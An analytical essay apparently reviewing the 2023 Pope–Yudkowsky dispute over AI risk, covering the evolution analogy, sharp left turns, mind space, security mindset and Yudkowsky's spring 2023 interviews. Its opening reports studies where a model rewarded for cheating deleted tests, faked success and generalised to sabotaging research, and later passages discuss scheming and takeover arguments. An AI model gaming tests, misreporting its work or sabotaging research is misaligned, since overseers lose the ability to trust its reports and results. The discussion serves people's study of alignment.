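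These results support part of what Pope wrote. The bad behavior started when training rewarded cheating, and preventing the cheating prevented the rest. But he also wrote that a learner rewarded for something will tend to do similar things in future. In this experiment, the behavior spread from passing a test dishonestly to sabotaging research, a much wider range of "similar" things than most people would guess.

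The same team found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model had learned something different from the same reward, which fits another passage in the 2023 essay, where Pope writes that a reward's effect depends partly on what the agent was thinking before it received it. The remedy also fits his view that people can repair such failures with ordinary methods. But his one-line advice is incomplete, because developers also need to know how a model interprets a reward. By 2026 the crudest cheating, such as deleting tests, had become less common, but users still complained of models that tried to look successful when they weren't.

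Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether a trained system wants the thing it was rewarded for. Yudkowsky had made what he called a wild guess that an AI trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict than real people. Pope answers that these models predict text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill but never digs out a lake bed to get lower. He first wrote that the same is true of humans, since our brains constantly predict what we are about to see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make that easier. He later conceded that this went slightly too far, because people can learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Reward hacking doesn't settle the question, because a model that deletes a test might want a high score or might just have a habit that scored well.

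### Why humans leapt ahead

The prize-winning essay is mostly about capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable across many fields at once, and that alignment techniques will stop working when this happens. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and cites humans as a precedent, because they went from stone tools to rockets very quickly after a very long period of slow biological change.

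Pope thinks culture fully explains this leap. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years. In most animals, nearly all of that learning dies with the individual, and evolution makes only one small adjustment per generation. Humans pass some of their learning on. Even if only one part in ten thousand survives, that is about 100,000 times what evolution adds in a generation. In his view, then, the leap came from keeping some of the enormous amount of learning that earlier animals had lost. He argues that AI companies have no similar gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete.

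He illustrates this with a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. It turns out that insane space clowns run the company and fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this, except not to hire the clowns. To repeat the human leap by the same route, he writes, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately build a learning process inside the main one, with no mention of human values in its objective;
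2. give it about a billion times more power to learn than the main one has;
3. let it run without any supervision.

Mowshowitz asked why it has to be deliberate, and why the figure has to be a billion. A much smaller advantage might be enough to cause trouble. Pope replied that he was describing only what would reproduce the human leap, not every way AI could go wrong. That is a fair answer, but it limits how much the essay can reassure anyone.

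Mowshowitz's main objection is that human history must raise our worry about AI at least a little, because we would surely worry less if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. Pope answered that the human leap is strong evidence for a general tendency towards sudden leaps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thinks that culture made the leap nearly certain either way, in which case it is no evidence for the tendency.

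A small calculation shows how far apart Pope and Mowshowitz are. Suppose someone gives even odds that such a general tendency exists, and thinks the human leap was certain if it does. If the leap was impossible without the tendency, seeing it proves the tendency exists, whereas if Pope's explanation is right, the odds stay at 50%. Now suppose this person is 80% confident in Pope's explanation, and thinks the leap would have required the tendency if that explanation is wrong. Then the chance of a leap without the tendency is 0.8, and the new estimate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. So Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, and Pope is right that the evidence is weak if his explanation is probably correct.

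One critic pointed out that other animals also pass on what they have learned without using genes, for example by teaching their young or letting them imitate, so it's odd that only humans gained so much from it. Pope replied that those channels were already carrying about as much as they could, so useful knowledge couldn't keep building up from one generation to the next. The critic's broader complaint was that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to be confident in any single explanation. The decisive step might have been language, fire, or some lucky first idea. That complaint seems right, and it's a reason not to raise the 80% estimate toward 100%.

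Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress in AI. He says it could happen if AIs took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He thinks both would be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no serious conflict in any of the 88 pairs, except for methods that depend on a model's internal details. He suggests that researchers pick pairs at random and check. Mowshowitz thinks the two routes look much like human culture. If thousands of copies of an AI can each do a human researcher's work, and do it faster, he would call the result a sharp enough turn whatever its cause.

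### Do reasoning models bring the analogy back?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and alignment, raised a different objection in a comment under the prize-winning essay. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes noted that the language models of 2023 could not learn autonomously, while humans can, and so can AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. He expected language models to gain this ability at some point, which would mean there was a large untapped source of progress after all. Pope replied that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its good work from its bad work, which is easy in chess because games have winners, but hard in science because there is no automatic test of which of two theories is better.

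Later developments partly support both Byrnes and Pope. Byrnes was right that language models would learn from more than human examples. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct results. As Pope predicted, this has worked best where a computer can check the answer, and much of the progress has come in mathematics and programming.

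These models also led a commenter to ask Pope whether the evolution analogy had become respectable again. A long chain of thought is a bit like an animal's lifetime, since the model does a lot of thinking between weight updates. Another commenter gave two reasons for doubt. Developers can train on the reasoning itself as well as the outcome, whereas evolution never had access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each problem with everything it has learned about people, unlike a newborn animal. The first difference may not last, since the same commenter expected developers to let models reason in an internal code that humans can't read.

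The numbers also support Pope here. To match his figure for a human generation, a chain of thought would need about a billion steps between adjustments, which would take nearly four months of continuous writing at 100 word fragments a second. But another comment raises a stronger objection to his argument. Once a person proves a theorem, others can use it for ever, whereas a language model that proves one in a conversation normally loses the result when the conversation ends. Pope had assumed that AI already has its equivalent of culture, and in this respect it plainly doesn't yet.

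### How many kinds of mind are there?

On the podcast, Yudkowsky described all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. He argued that if engineers build a mind without knowing how to aim for a particular kind, they will almost certainly get an alien one.

Pope objects that the size of the sphere is irrelevant, because engineers can't reach most of it. Real data with many dimensions tend to lie along thin strands with vast empty space between them, in what he describes as a sparse hairball. He expects the same of minds that people could build, and gives some evidence from neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. In another, parts of separately trained networks worked when joined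 together, without retraining. The brain and the language models of 2023 also learned in roughly similar ways, mostly by prediction with some reward on top. And nearly all the large models learned from human writing, often from the same collection of web pages.

This is a good objection to the sphere, which was only an illustration, but it does less to show that the minds on the reachable strands are kind. Two networks can represent the world in nearly the same way and still act differently, just as a burglar and a locksmith use the same knowledge of locks differently. Mowshowitz complains that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs when they favour optimism but rejects the parallel with evolution when it doesn't. Pope's defence is that the brain and a neural network share causes that play similar roles, while evolution and AI training don't. This is consistent, but the conclusion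 then depends on which similarities matter, which is what they disagree about.

The argument from human writing has also weakened since 2023. By 2026, AI companies were spending billions of dollars on tasks for trial-and-error training, which rewards a model for solving a problem whether or not it does so as a human would. Models still start from human text, but a growing share of what they learn comes from other training.

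### The strawberry

Pope thinks that Yudkowsky's task of safely copying a strawberry is a strange thing to ask for. No upbringing could produce a person who valued copying a strawberry and nothing else, so he sees no reason to demand it of an AI. Developers can most easily teach a behaviour when they have many examples of it, and they have a great many examples of people being helpful but roughly none of people copying strawberries cell by cell. He adds that nobody should want a technique that works equally well for every goal, because it would work just as well for instilling an obsession with paper clips.

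Part of this doesn't address Yudkowsky's challenge, which was to build an AI that performs one narrow task safely, whatever other values it has, as long as they don't interfere. But Pope also answers the question as Yudkowsky posed it. He would train an AI on broad aims such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, then give it the strawberry task, with people supervising many small steps of research. He compares this to poetry, where the best programs are general language models that someone has asked for a poem.

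Later systems have behaved more as Pope would expect. By 2026 people were giving the same general models a huge variety of narrow tasks, and the models mostly did them, accepted new instructions halfway through, and showed no lasting commitment to the task. Yudkowsky could reply that none of these models can copy a strawberry, and that he expects the trouble to begin with systems that can. The later evidence therefore counts against the idea that narrow instructions are hard to convey, but it is only weak evidence about what a system able to copy a strawberry would do.

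### Is alignment like computer security?

Pope doubts that the "security mindset", which Yudkowsky finds lacking in optimists, carries over from computer security to machine learning, because neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket or a code. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers with little loss, and add or subtract skills through arithmetic on the weights. They can also double a model's size without much going wrong, whereas a rocket blows up if you double its fuel tank at random. He also imagines a parenting book based on the security mindset, which would promise parents provable control over their children's goals.

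Pope's better point is that security experts have an opponent. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers soon learn to use the other 1%. But if an alignment technique works 99% of the time, gradient descent won't look for a way round it. Users do try to trick chatbots, but Pope says the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. He also thinks an AI could learn to avoid situations that would corrupt it, much as decent people avoid being tortured into betraying their friends.

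Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create an opponent, the misaligned AI. He thinks researchers should aim never to create one, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants the same. But the studies of reward hacking suggest that something like an opponent can appear earlier. A model in training tries many approaches and repeats whatever scores well, so it may well find any flaw in the scoring, even without malice. A developer who writes tests for such a model does need to consider how it could pass them without doing the intended task.

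The 99% figure also needs care. If companies build a hundred powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Pope suggests in a footnote that developers could train several versions and have them check each other. If two versions each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 times. But versions trained with the same data and methods may well fail together. Yudkowsky set a far lower bar in "AGI Ruin" and would gladly accept 99%, but he doubts that anyone will get near it, or could tell if they had.

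Yudkowsky told the hosts that people in computer security prove themselves by breaking things. Pope answers that in alignment nobody can agree on what counts as broken. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that learn to recognise human happiness and find it rewarding. Yudkowsky said that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he says Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't refute it, because the prediction rests on untested beliefs about powerful minds. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky, but it's also a reason to be nervous, because researchers who can't agree on whether a plan has failed can't easily tell whether one has worked.

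### Will current methods get there?

Pope understood Yudkowsky to think that the methods behind ChatGPT would not lead to general AI, but that heavy investment in AI might produce a method that does, and that the world would end shortly afterwards. Pope was more optimistic about the existing methods. He listed eleven alternatives that researchers had tried, several of which sound alarming, such as networks that edit their own weights. Most had not worked very well. When one did, the alignment techniques usually worked with it. His eleventh example, in which a model rewrites its own future training data, is a method that Anthropic uses to make its models safer.

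Pope also answered the argument from Go. He said a computer could probably teach itself to sort lists at a superhuman level in about a second, and nobody would conclude from that that general intelligence is about to explode. He argued that a single narrow skill can improve very suddenly, while overall ability rises more smoothly because it averages over many skills. This was a good reply to what Yudkowsky had said on the podcast, although the two were talking about different things when they discussed a nearby remark about AIs that improve as they run.

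The record since 2023 favours Pope on this dispute. Companies got much further with large language models than Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and by 2026 they were using them heavily in their own research. They changed how they trained the models, adding far more trial and error, but they didn't have to discard their alignment techniques and start again. Mowshowitz considers this only weak evidence. His worry was always that the techniques will break when systems become much more capable, so both sides expected them to work at the present level. That's reasonable, but a prediction that can't be proved wrong until then isn't much use to people who have to decide sooner.

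Pope used the same part of the dispute to question Yudkowsky's judgement. He finds it patronising of Yudkowsky to attribute optimism to inexperience, and points out that experienced theorists were once sure that very large networks would memorise their data and learn nothing general. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that a neural network would think because it resembles a brain. In a later exchange with Paul Christiano, he assumed that a well-known way of training image generators could not have worked at the first attempt, but its inventor says that getting it to work took less than a day. One wrong guess about the history of machine learning proves little, but it is relevant because Yudkowsky was asking his listeners to trust his sense of how hard such things are.

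### The rocket that flies twice as high

The rocket comparison baffled Pope. Yudkowsky had used it to argue that any mistake of his was unlikely to make the problem easier. If someone has many reasons for believing something, and learns that one of them is wrong, he should on average believe it less. Suppose that Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 0.95 (he gave no figure on the show). Suppose too that there's a 20% chance that somebody will refute one of his arguments, and that this would bring him down to 0.85. His present estimate has to equal the average of his possible future ones:

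0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × *x* = 0.95

So *x* is 0.975. Yudkowsky should become more confident if nobody refutes the argument and less confident if somebody does. He can't expect both results to make him gloomier. In Pope's version of the analogy, Yudkowsky is a bystander who predicts that someone else's rocket will crash, so if he turns out to be wrong about rockets, the crew's chances improve.

Pope noticed an ambiguity, however, when he typed the passage out. Yudkowsky mentions "those people who don't think alignment's going to be all that hard", and in speech it isn't clear whether the phrase belongs to the sentence before it or the one after. If the rocket builders stand for the optimists, Pope accepts the logic, because someone at 0.05 who finds a mistake in his own reasons for optimism should become more worried. Pope listened to the clip again, checked the transcript Rob Bensinger had posted,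 and decided that Yudkowsky meant himself.

More charitably, Yudkowsky may think success is unlikely before anyone considers the details, because a new and complicated machine has many more ways to fail than to work. If so, most surprises about the machine would be bad news. Pope considers a similar case, in which a person starts by putting the chance of survival at one in a million, then finds enough hopeful evidence to raise it to one in ten thousand. For that person, discovering an error in the evidence would be bad news. But Pope says Yudkowsky doesn't talk that way, since most of the evidence Yudkowsky cites points toward doom.

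Pope applies the same rule here that Mowshowitz later used against him over evolution. If finding something would make you more hopeful, not finding it has to make you less hopeful, even if only slightly.

The rule doesn't determine the size of the change, which depends on how the risks combine. If there are three independent obstacles, each with a 63% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one kills us is 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. Removing one completely would lower that only to about 86%. Hanson pictured doom as a chain of assumptions that all have to hold. Four assumptions that are each 98.7% likely also give about 95%, but if one is false, that whole route to doom is gone. Pope's objections about evolution, mind space and security would therefore lower the estimate far more under Hanson's picture, and Yudkowsky never said on Bankless which picture he held.

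## Was it fair to hold a podcast to the standard of a paper?

Yudkowsky commented on *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that it was "kinda long" and asked Pope which part was strongest, so that he could check, if he had time, whether that part survived a reply. He added that, like another commenter, he didn't see why anyone would respond to a simplified, off-the-cuff podcast when he had argued the case in more detail elsewhere.

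Pope's essay is over 9,000 words long, and several readers thought Yudkowsky, of all people, had no business complaining about its length. Pope instead suggested two parts he could respond to. He felt surest about a short passage on whether current AIs improve themselves, telling Yudkowsky he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". He was more interested in Yudkowsky's response on evolution, but warned him that this part was much longer and left the choice to him.

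Yudkowsky chose the short passage. On the podcast he had said that a Go program taught itself to play without a system that "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lifetimes. Pope took him to mean that AIs don't get better at learning during training. He objected that they do, because the more a language model has been trained, the more it draws broad lessons from new examples instead of memorising them. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" him, and that he had meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it.

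Engineers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. If a thousand people then ask it for tax advice, its weights stay the same, whereas an accountant who had answered a thousand clients would have learned something. Yudkowsky was talking about that difference. OpenAI released GPT-4, a later example, the month after the interview.

Pope accepted the correction straight away and admitted that he had never thought to compare a whole human life with a single run of a finished model. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his essay, and noted that it fitted a passage about human brains learning at "runtime" that he had already read in Yudkowsky's written exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander.

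### Was the corrected claim right?

Pope then argued that the corrected claim was wrong for much the same reason as the original. He agreed that GPT-4's weights stay fixed while it runs, but denied that AI would leap ahead once somebody changed this.

His example was AlphaGo Zero, the Go program Yudkowsky had been describing. It adjusted its weights only after playing a batch of games and checking which ones it had won, so it didn't learn during a game. DeepMind could instead have had the program choose one move in each of many positions, estimate how good each move was, and adjust its weights after every move. That would have required a second model to score individual moves, and the team wanted to show that wins and losses were enough. OpenAI could likewise update GPT-4 during a conversation, but that would cost more, and malicious users could feed the model bad data.

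Researchers had already built systems that learn as they run, and Pope said these didn't need dramatically less data than ordinary ones. He concluded that AIs were worse than people at continuous learning but could already do some of it, and would improve gradually. He also noted that GPT-4 can pick up a new task from instructions in a conversation without any change to its weights, which arguably counts as getting smarter as it runs.

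Yudkowsky didn't reply to any of this. Pope's evidence has some weight, but it comes from early attempts, which can mislead. Another commenter made this point about the essay's eleven alternative training methods, recalling that neural networks also worked poorly until people had enough computing power to make them very large. So Yudkowsky was right about what he had meant, but he and Pope didn't settle whether his point supports his forecast of sudden progress.

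He also didn't respond to the evolution points in the thread, though his one correction is relevant to them. When Yudkowsky compares people with AIs, he treats evolution as the training and a human life as a run of the trained model. Pope treats the human life as the training, and most of his case against the evolution analogy depends on that choice. The misunderstanding about GPT-4 was therefore a small instance of their largest disagreement, and neither of them pointed this out.

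Another reader more or less answered Pope's argument about evolution in a point-by-point reply to his essay. Pope had told this reader that evolution works so differently from gradient descent that its results are nearly useless for predicting how AI training will turn out. The reader responded by comparing a chatbot's long training to a species' long history, and the conversation that follows training to a single life. A defender of Yudkowsky might answer Pope this way, but Yudkowsky didn't answer him on this point. He evidently wasn't persuaded, since he used the evolution analogy again in the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025.

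Pope had hoped to avoid such misunderstandings. He opened his essay with Hanson's remark about outsiders who never learn a small group's private language, and he called himself an "alignment insider". He had read the Sequences, "AGI Ruin" and much else by Yudkowsky, but he still misread the ordinary phrase "as you run it". If Pope misread it, a cryptocurrency investor listening on the way to work had little chance of understanding it.

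### Which version should a critic answer?

In a further comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still surprised anyone would choose to engage with an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience. He said people who wanted to grapple with his ideas should instead respond to one item from "A List of Lethalities", the numbered list in "AGI Ruin".

Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post called *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment*. It was about item 16, in which Yudkowsky makes the evolution argument and calls human evolution the only case we know about. Pope reported that the post had drawn less than 5% as many comments in those seven months as his reply to the podcast got in a day. The reply had 230 comments by January 2025, so the earlier post can't have had more than eleven when Pope made the comparison.

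A commenter who seems to help run LessWrong said that people enjoy pointing out flaws in popular, off-the-cuff talks, and that many of the comments on such threads come from readers who are slightly annoyed and misunderstanding each other. If that's right, a critic who follows Yudkowsky's advice will have a better text to work with but hardly any readers.

Yudkowsky had reasonable grounds for not writing a full reply. He had already argued at length with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who know the subject as well as anyone, and one defender doubted that he would learn much from another critic. Many people also want his limited time. He did ask for the strongest point and answer it, which is more than most authors do for a stranger's 9,000-word rebuttal. It is also hard to tell exactly what someone means from speech, a difficulty Pope had with the rocket comparison.

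The complaint about the podcast is harder to defend. One commenter pointed out that the Bankless transcript doesn't mention the List, LessWrong or the Sequences, and asked how a listener was supposed to find them. The commenter had assumed Pope was such a listener, and found Yudkowsky's grumpiness more reasonable after learning that Pope had commented on the List the year before. That excuses Yudkowsky's irritation with Pope, but the episode's large audience still had no way of knowing that Yudkowsky considered the podcast the wrong version of his argument to examine.

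Another commenter distinguished the conversation in which researchers develop and test theories from the one in which the public picks up ideas from well-known speakers and acts on them. Yudkowsky joined the public conversation when he went on Bankless, and Pope joined it when he replied. On this view, Pope was mainly addressing listeners who had absorbed Yudkowsky's ideas. The commenter thought a reply from Yudkowsky would have helped those listeners even if he learned nothing from writing it, but that he would have been wiser to say nothing if he wasn't willing to reply properly.

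When Pope posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who works in global health found it unusually clear and could follow most of it.

The fuller version also has problems. The List isn't a paper, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, called it the definitive list of Yudkowsky's "rants", a word Yudkowsky had used himself. Some people wanted a paper. When Yudkowsky appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that April, a commenter on *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, a LessWrong post about the interview, wished he had spent the time on a complete, coherent paper with references.

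Critics were still making a similar complaint two and a half years later. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the matter. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to answer the people who say their work will destroy the world, but could find no standard argument or single text to respond to. They thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest to a canonical case, but criticised it for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies. A critic looking for a rigorous version of the case may therefore not find one in the podcast, the List or the book.

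Whether it was fair for Pope to criticise the podcast depends on the passage. Holding a tired man on a podcast to the exact wording of "gets smarter as you run it" makes no sense, and Pope was right to withdraw his first objection when he learned what the phrase meant. But Bankless was a fair source for the evolution argument, because Yudkowsky makes nearly the same argument in item 16 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", with the same example and the same confidence. Yudkowsky could leave out technical detail in an interview, but listeners who were told that they were all going to die were entitled to a defence of that conclusion.

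### What does a refusal to engage tell a non-expert?

One reader called Yudkowsky's first comment "enraging", because people worried about AI often complain that critics ignore their arguments, and this critic had addressed them. Another said Yudkowsky couldn't advocate a policy that might lead to armed conflict, even nuclear war, while refusing to engage with people who had seriously tried to show it was unnecessary. A defender replied that not answering every careful critic is different from refusing to engage with any.

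Even a reader who had donated to MIRI and had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about AI since reading the Sequences years before found the reply "insanely disappointing". The reader said it had slightly lowered their P(doom).

That can be a sensible response, depending on how often Yudkowsky answers critics who are wrong. Suppose he gets so many critiques that he leaves 95% of sound ones and 90% of unsound ones without a full reply. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that Pope's essay is sound, and then sees no full reply, should raise that to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the same reader would put P(doom) at 60% if Pope is right and 80% if he is wrong, the estimate falls from 70% to about 69.7%. But if Yudkowsky fully answered half of the unsound critiques, the same silence would raise the probability that the essay is sound to about 66% and lower P(doom) to about 67%. These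 figures are invented, but the change in P(doom) is small in both cases, so "slightly" is about the right word.

Another commenter went much further and concluded that people should ignore Yudkowsky's arguments because no evidence would make him more optimistic. The exchange doesn't support that, since he may have had a good answer on evolution and not bothered to write it down. Readers can conclude only that he didn't give one there, and that his objection to the podcast wasn't his whole reason for not answering, because Pope had shown him a critique of the List and he didn't respond to that in the thread either.

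The same commenter complained that Yudkowsky ignored good news, such as a method for teaching a language model human preferences from the start of its training instead of at the end. The commenter thought the results showed that people could align AIs to any goal they wanted. Someone else asked how experiments on what a language model writes could show that much, and the two agreed that their disagreement depended on whether the technique would keep working on more capable systems. A commenter who made the same case elsewhere under the essay, probably the same person, later withdrew most of it and reported becoming somewhat more pessimistic, so Yudkowsky's silence on the method looks more reasonable now than it did at the time.

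There was a good reason for Yudkowsky to ask for Pope's strongest point in public, though a few readers thought he should have asked in private. Any long essay contains a mistake, so readers would have learned very little from a misreading in a passage Yudkowsky had picked himself. They learned more because Pope picked the passage. But Pope picked it as the place where he was surest that Yudkowsky was wrong, and readers can infer little from a misreading there about the evolution argument, which Pope cared about more.

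Votes don't help answer the question either. One reader wondered why such a brusque comment had such a high score, and another explained that LessWrong starts comments by established users at a higher score. The second reader had also suggested that Yudkowsky use a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, to decide whether the essay was worth his time, and had opened one.

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments could look at Yudkowsky's past predictions instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes this approach. Its author kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good track record and disagreed. The assessment isn't neutral, because the author also thought Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom was mistaken and feared it would do real damage if it spread. A poor record would be a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it wouldn't show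 that Pope is right about evolution.

Readers can instead read the arguments, as a reviewer of Pope's essay did in January 2025. The reviewer called it perhaps the most detailed piece of scepticism about AI risk of 2023, and lowered their P(doom) "strongly", citing its thoroughness and clarity. They didn't mention how Yudkowsky had replied to it.

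## How clearly did the case come across in the long interviews of spring 2023?

Yudkowsky gave three long interviews in the spring of 2023, to hosts with very different styles. Lex Fridman let him talk and moved freely between subjects. Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours trying out his own reasons for thinking that humanity would probably survive. Russ Roberts, an economist, interviewed him for an hour and 18 minutes in EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), released on 8 May. All three hosts got to the question of why AI would kill everyone, but Yudkowsky's answers were clear only to people who already knew some of the vocabulary.

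### Why would AI kill everyone?

Roberts opened with this question. Yudkowsky replied that people have different reasons for expecting to survive, and that answering one of them would seem irrelevant to everyone else. He offered to explain why gradient descent doesn't produce a mind that wants whatever its trainers reward, but then asked Roberts why he didn't already believe the conclusion. In "AGI Ruin" he had blamed the same problem for his failure to write a good introduction. On EconTalk he tried to avoid it by having Roberts give his reasons first.

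The case came across badly in Yudkowsky's EconTalk interview with Roberts. A listener who wrote about the episode in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, was already mostly convinced of Yudkowsky's case but called the conversation a "train wreck". By this account, Roberts repeatedly offered weak arguments and Yudkowsky pointed out their flaws. A newcomer would have heard replies to weak objections before hearing the case itself. EconTalk's description of the episode gives the conclusion, that everyone will die once AI becomes smarter than people, but leaves out the reasons. The description is partly advertising, so it's weak evidence of what Roberts had understood.

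Listeners to the Lex Fridman Podcast had to wait an hour and 35 minutes for the chapter on how AGI may kill us, according to the episode's outline. The earlier chapters covered GPT-4, whether companies should publish their models, what AGI is, and alignment.

Fridman and Yudkowsky didn't arrive at a definition of AGI. Fridman asked whether Yudkowsky would know general intelligence when he saw it, and Yudkowsky answered that if the change is gradual enough, it's always hard to tell around the edges. He thought GPT-4 might be on the threshold. He had expected a sharper break, with one last discovery after which a system would clearly be general. One listener found the exchange confusing and concluded that Yudkowsky saw recent progress as more gradual than his theory had led him to expect. Yudkowsky was being candid, but a newcomer could fairly have asked whether a gradual arrival made a sudden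 catastrophe less likely.

Another listener noticed that Yudkowsky had left a bigger gap by not properly explaining instrumental convergence, the reason even an AI with a harmless goal could come into conflict with people. The listener thought anyone who missed this step would assume the AI has to turn hostile first, which is harder to picture and sounds easier to prevent. A third listener agreed that Yudkowsky assumed too much background knowledge, but thought he conveyed the emotional side very well.

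Patel spent the first nine minutes on the TIME article, and Yudkowsky said in that time that he thought everyone was going to die. About 22 minutes in, Patel asked why an AI's drives, whatever they turned out to be, would be incompatible with human survival.

Yudkowsky's reply took 49 seconds. He said that training pushes a system towards a low score on a loss function, which measures its error, and that the system picks up drives that tend to go along with a low score. In his account, these drives become coherent goals as the system gets smarter, and it works out what kind of world would satisfy them best. For most goals that arise this way, that world has no humans in it. He added that this would be true even of an AI that only wanted to predict text, because the universe with the most predictable text doesn't contain people.

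This is a good summary for someone who knows the subject. A newcomer would struggle with it, because Yudkowsky didn't explain what a loss function is, or why an AI would modify itself or build a successor. He was vaguest about the most important step, from a bundle of drives to a single set of goals, where he said that "some kind of strange coherence" would appear. A sceptic would most want to know why it would appear, and how intelligent a system has to be before it does.

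Patel understood the argument well enough to restate part of it. He asked whether the AI would want a low loss, or have some other drive that had grown out of being trained for low loss. The second is closer to Yudkowsky's view, and many people who have heard the argument only once confuse the two.

### Patel's first objection: people turned out all right

Patel approached this objection in several ways. He first suggested that breeding people for friendliness and intelligence over many generations would produce very smart, friendly people. Yudkowsky answered that the breeder starts with minds much like ours, many of them already nice. Even so, he said, selecting for one trait brings others along, and people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been would turn out strange in ways nobody could predict.

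Patel then said that language models also start close to us because they learn from human writing. He argued that a model has to simulate the thoughts and feelings behind the text to produce it. Yudkowsky replied that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer doesn't become Buffy. Patel preferred to compare the model to a child, who is more likely to become nice when told to be nice than to fake it for twenty years. Yudkowsky answered that his parents raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and he learned to comply and give the right answers while taking his real outlook from their science fiction books.

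Patel pointed out that most children raised in a religion keep it. Yudkowsky replied that they do because the religions that survive are the ones that suit people, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose far more of its members. The reply is clever, but it helps Patel a little, because an AI may likewise keep what it learns from human writing if that writing suits it. Whether it does depends on how alien the AI is, which is what they were arguing about.

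Patel's best version of the objection was that training ought to favour a system that simply is what it appears to be, because a system that pretends is more complex, needing machinery for the pretence as well as for the behaviour. Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers train a language model to continue text by anyone on the internet, not to be any one person, so it has to detect who is talking and switch. A model that can imitate everyone isn't an average human, just as a chess player who can predict every player in a database isn't an average player.

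That answers the argument for the first stage of training. Patel's point has more force for the later stage, when companies train the model to behave consistently as a helpful assistant. He more or less raised this himself when he asked whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) might simply work and leave an actor with no schemes of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that the systems of the time weren't smart enough for deep scheming. He expected trouble later, because a system that can predict a person who reflects on himself and tries to change the world must be able to do that kind of thinking too. He thought the system would have to be somewhat smarter than the person it was imitating, just as an actor can't convincingly play someone cleverer than himself. He admitted that this logic wasn't airtight.

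Patel also asked Yudkowsky to concede a smaller point, that training on human text is at least safer than breeding AIs in some ruthless simulation with no human input. Yudkowsky said it might make success ten times likelier, but that this meant "0% instead of 0%". Patel noticed at once that saying we should be wary is different from saying there is no hope. Yudkowsky's arguments had mostly supported the first claim. A tenfold improvement hardly matters if the chance of success starts at 0.01%, but it would raise a 5% chance to 50%. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depended on his starting figure, which he gave without defending it.

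Patel tried to find hope by suggesting reasons an AI might keep people around, such as needing them to keep producing the data it learns from. Yudkowsky replied that if there are no humans left, there is no need to predict them. He complained that anyone can invent a contrived motive that happens to require happy humans, and said that the probability of such a story is basically zero once it runs past about five words.

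But Patel had said each time that he didn't think the particular story was likely, only that there might be many such stories. Twenty independent possibilities with a 1% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one comes true. If each has a one in a million chance, the total is negligible. Yudkowsky clearly believed the chances were more like one in a million, but he gave Patel little reason to agree beyond the claim that details make a story less likely, which is also true of stories about doom.

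### What people want from their children

Patel also questioned the evolution analogy, shortly after Quintin Pope had argued in writing that evolution and AI training are too different to compare. Patel accepted the comparison but said it gave grounds for hope, because most people still want children, have them and look after their relatives. He granted that people might spread their genes further by using fewer condoms and visiting sperm banks more often, but said that there are billions of humans and they are still passing on their genes successfully.

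Yudkowsky said people want children, which isn't the same as wanting to spread their genes. He imagined a company that offers to replace all of a child's DNA with a sturdier material carrying entirely new information. The child would still resemble its parents but would be healthier, a bit smarter and more cheerful. He thought many parents would accept, at least once their friends were doing it, and that smarter people would be more willing. They would get more of what they want from children without passing on any of their genes.

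Patel said that a gene copied into another material has still been copied. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be copying anything, since the company rewrites all of it. Patel doubted that most people would agree, and asked why they couldn't go by the evidence they had. He noted that people already live in conditions very unlike those of their ancestors and still have children. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has yet offered them a way to get everything they like about children without the DNA. He added that anyone could pay a laboratory to fill a jar with copies of their DNA, but nobody does.

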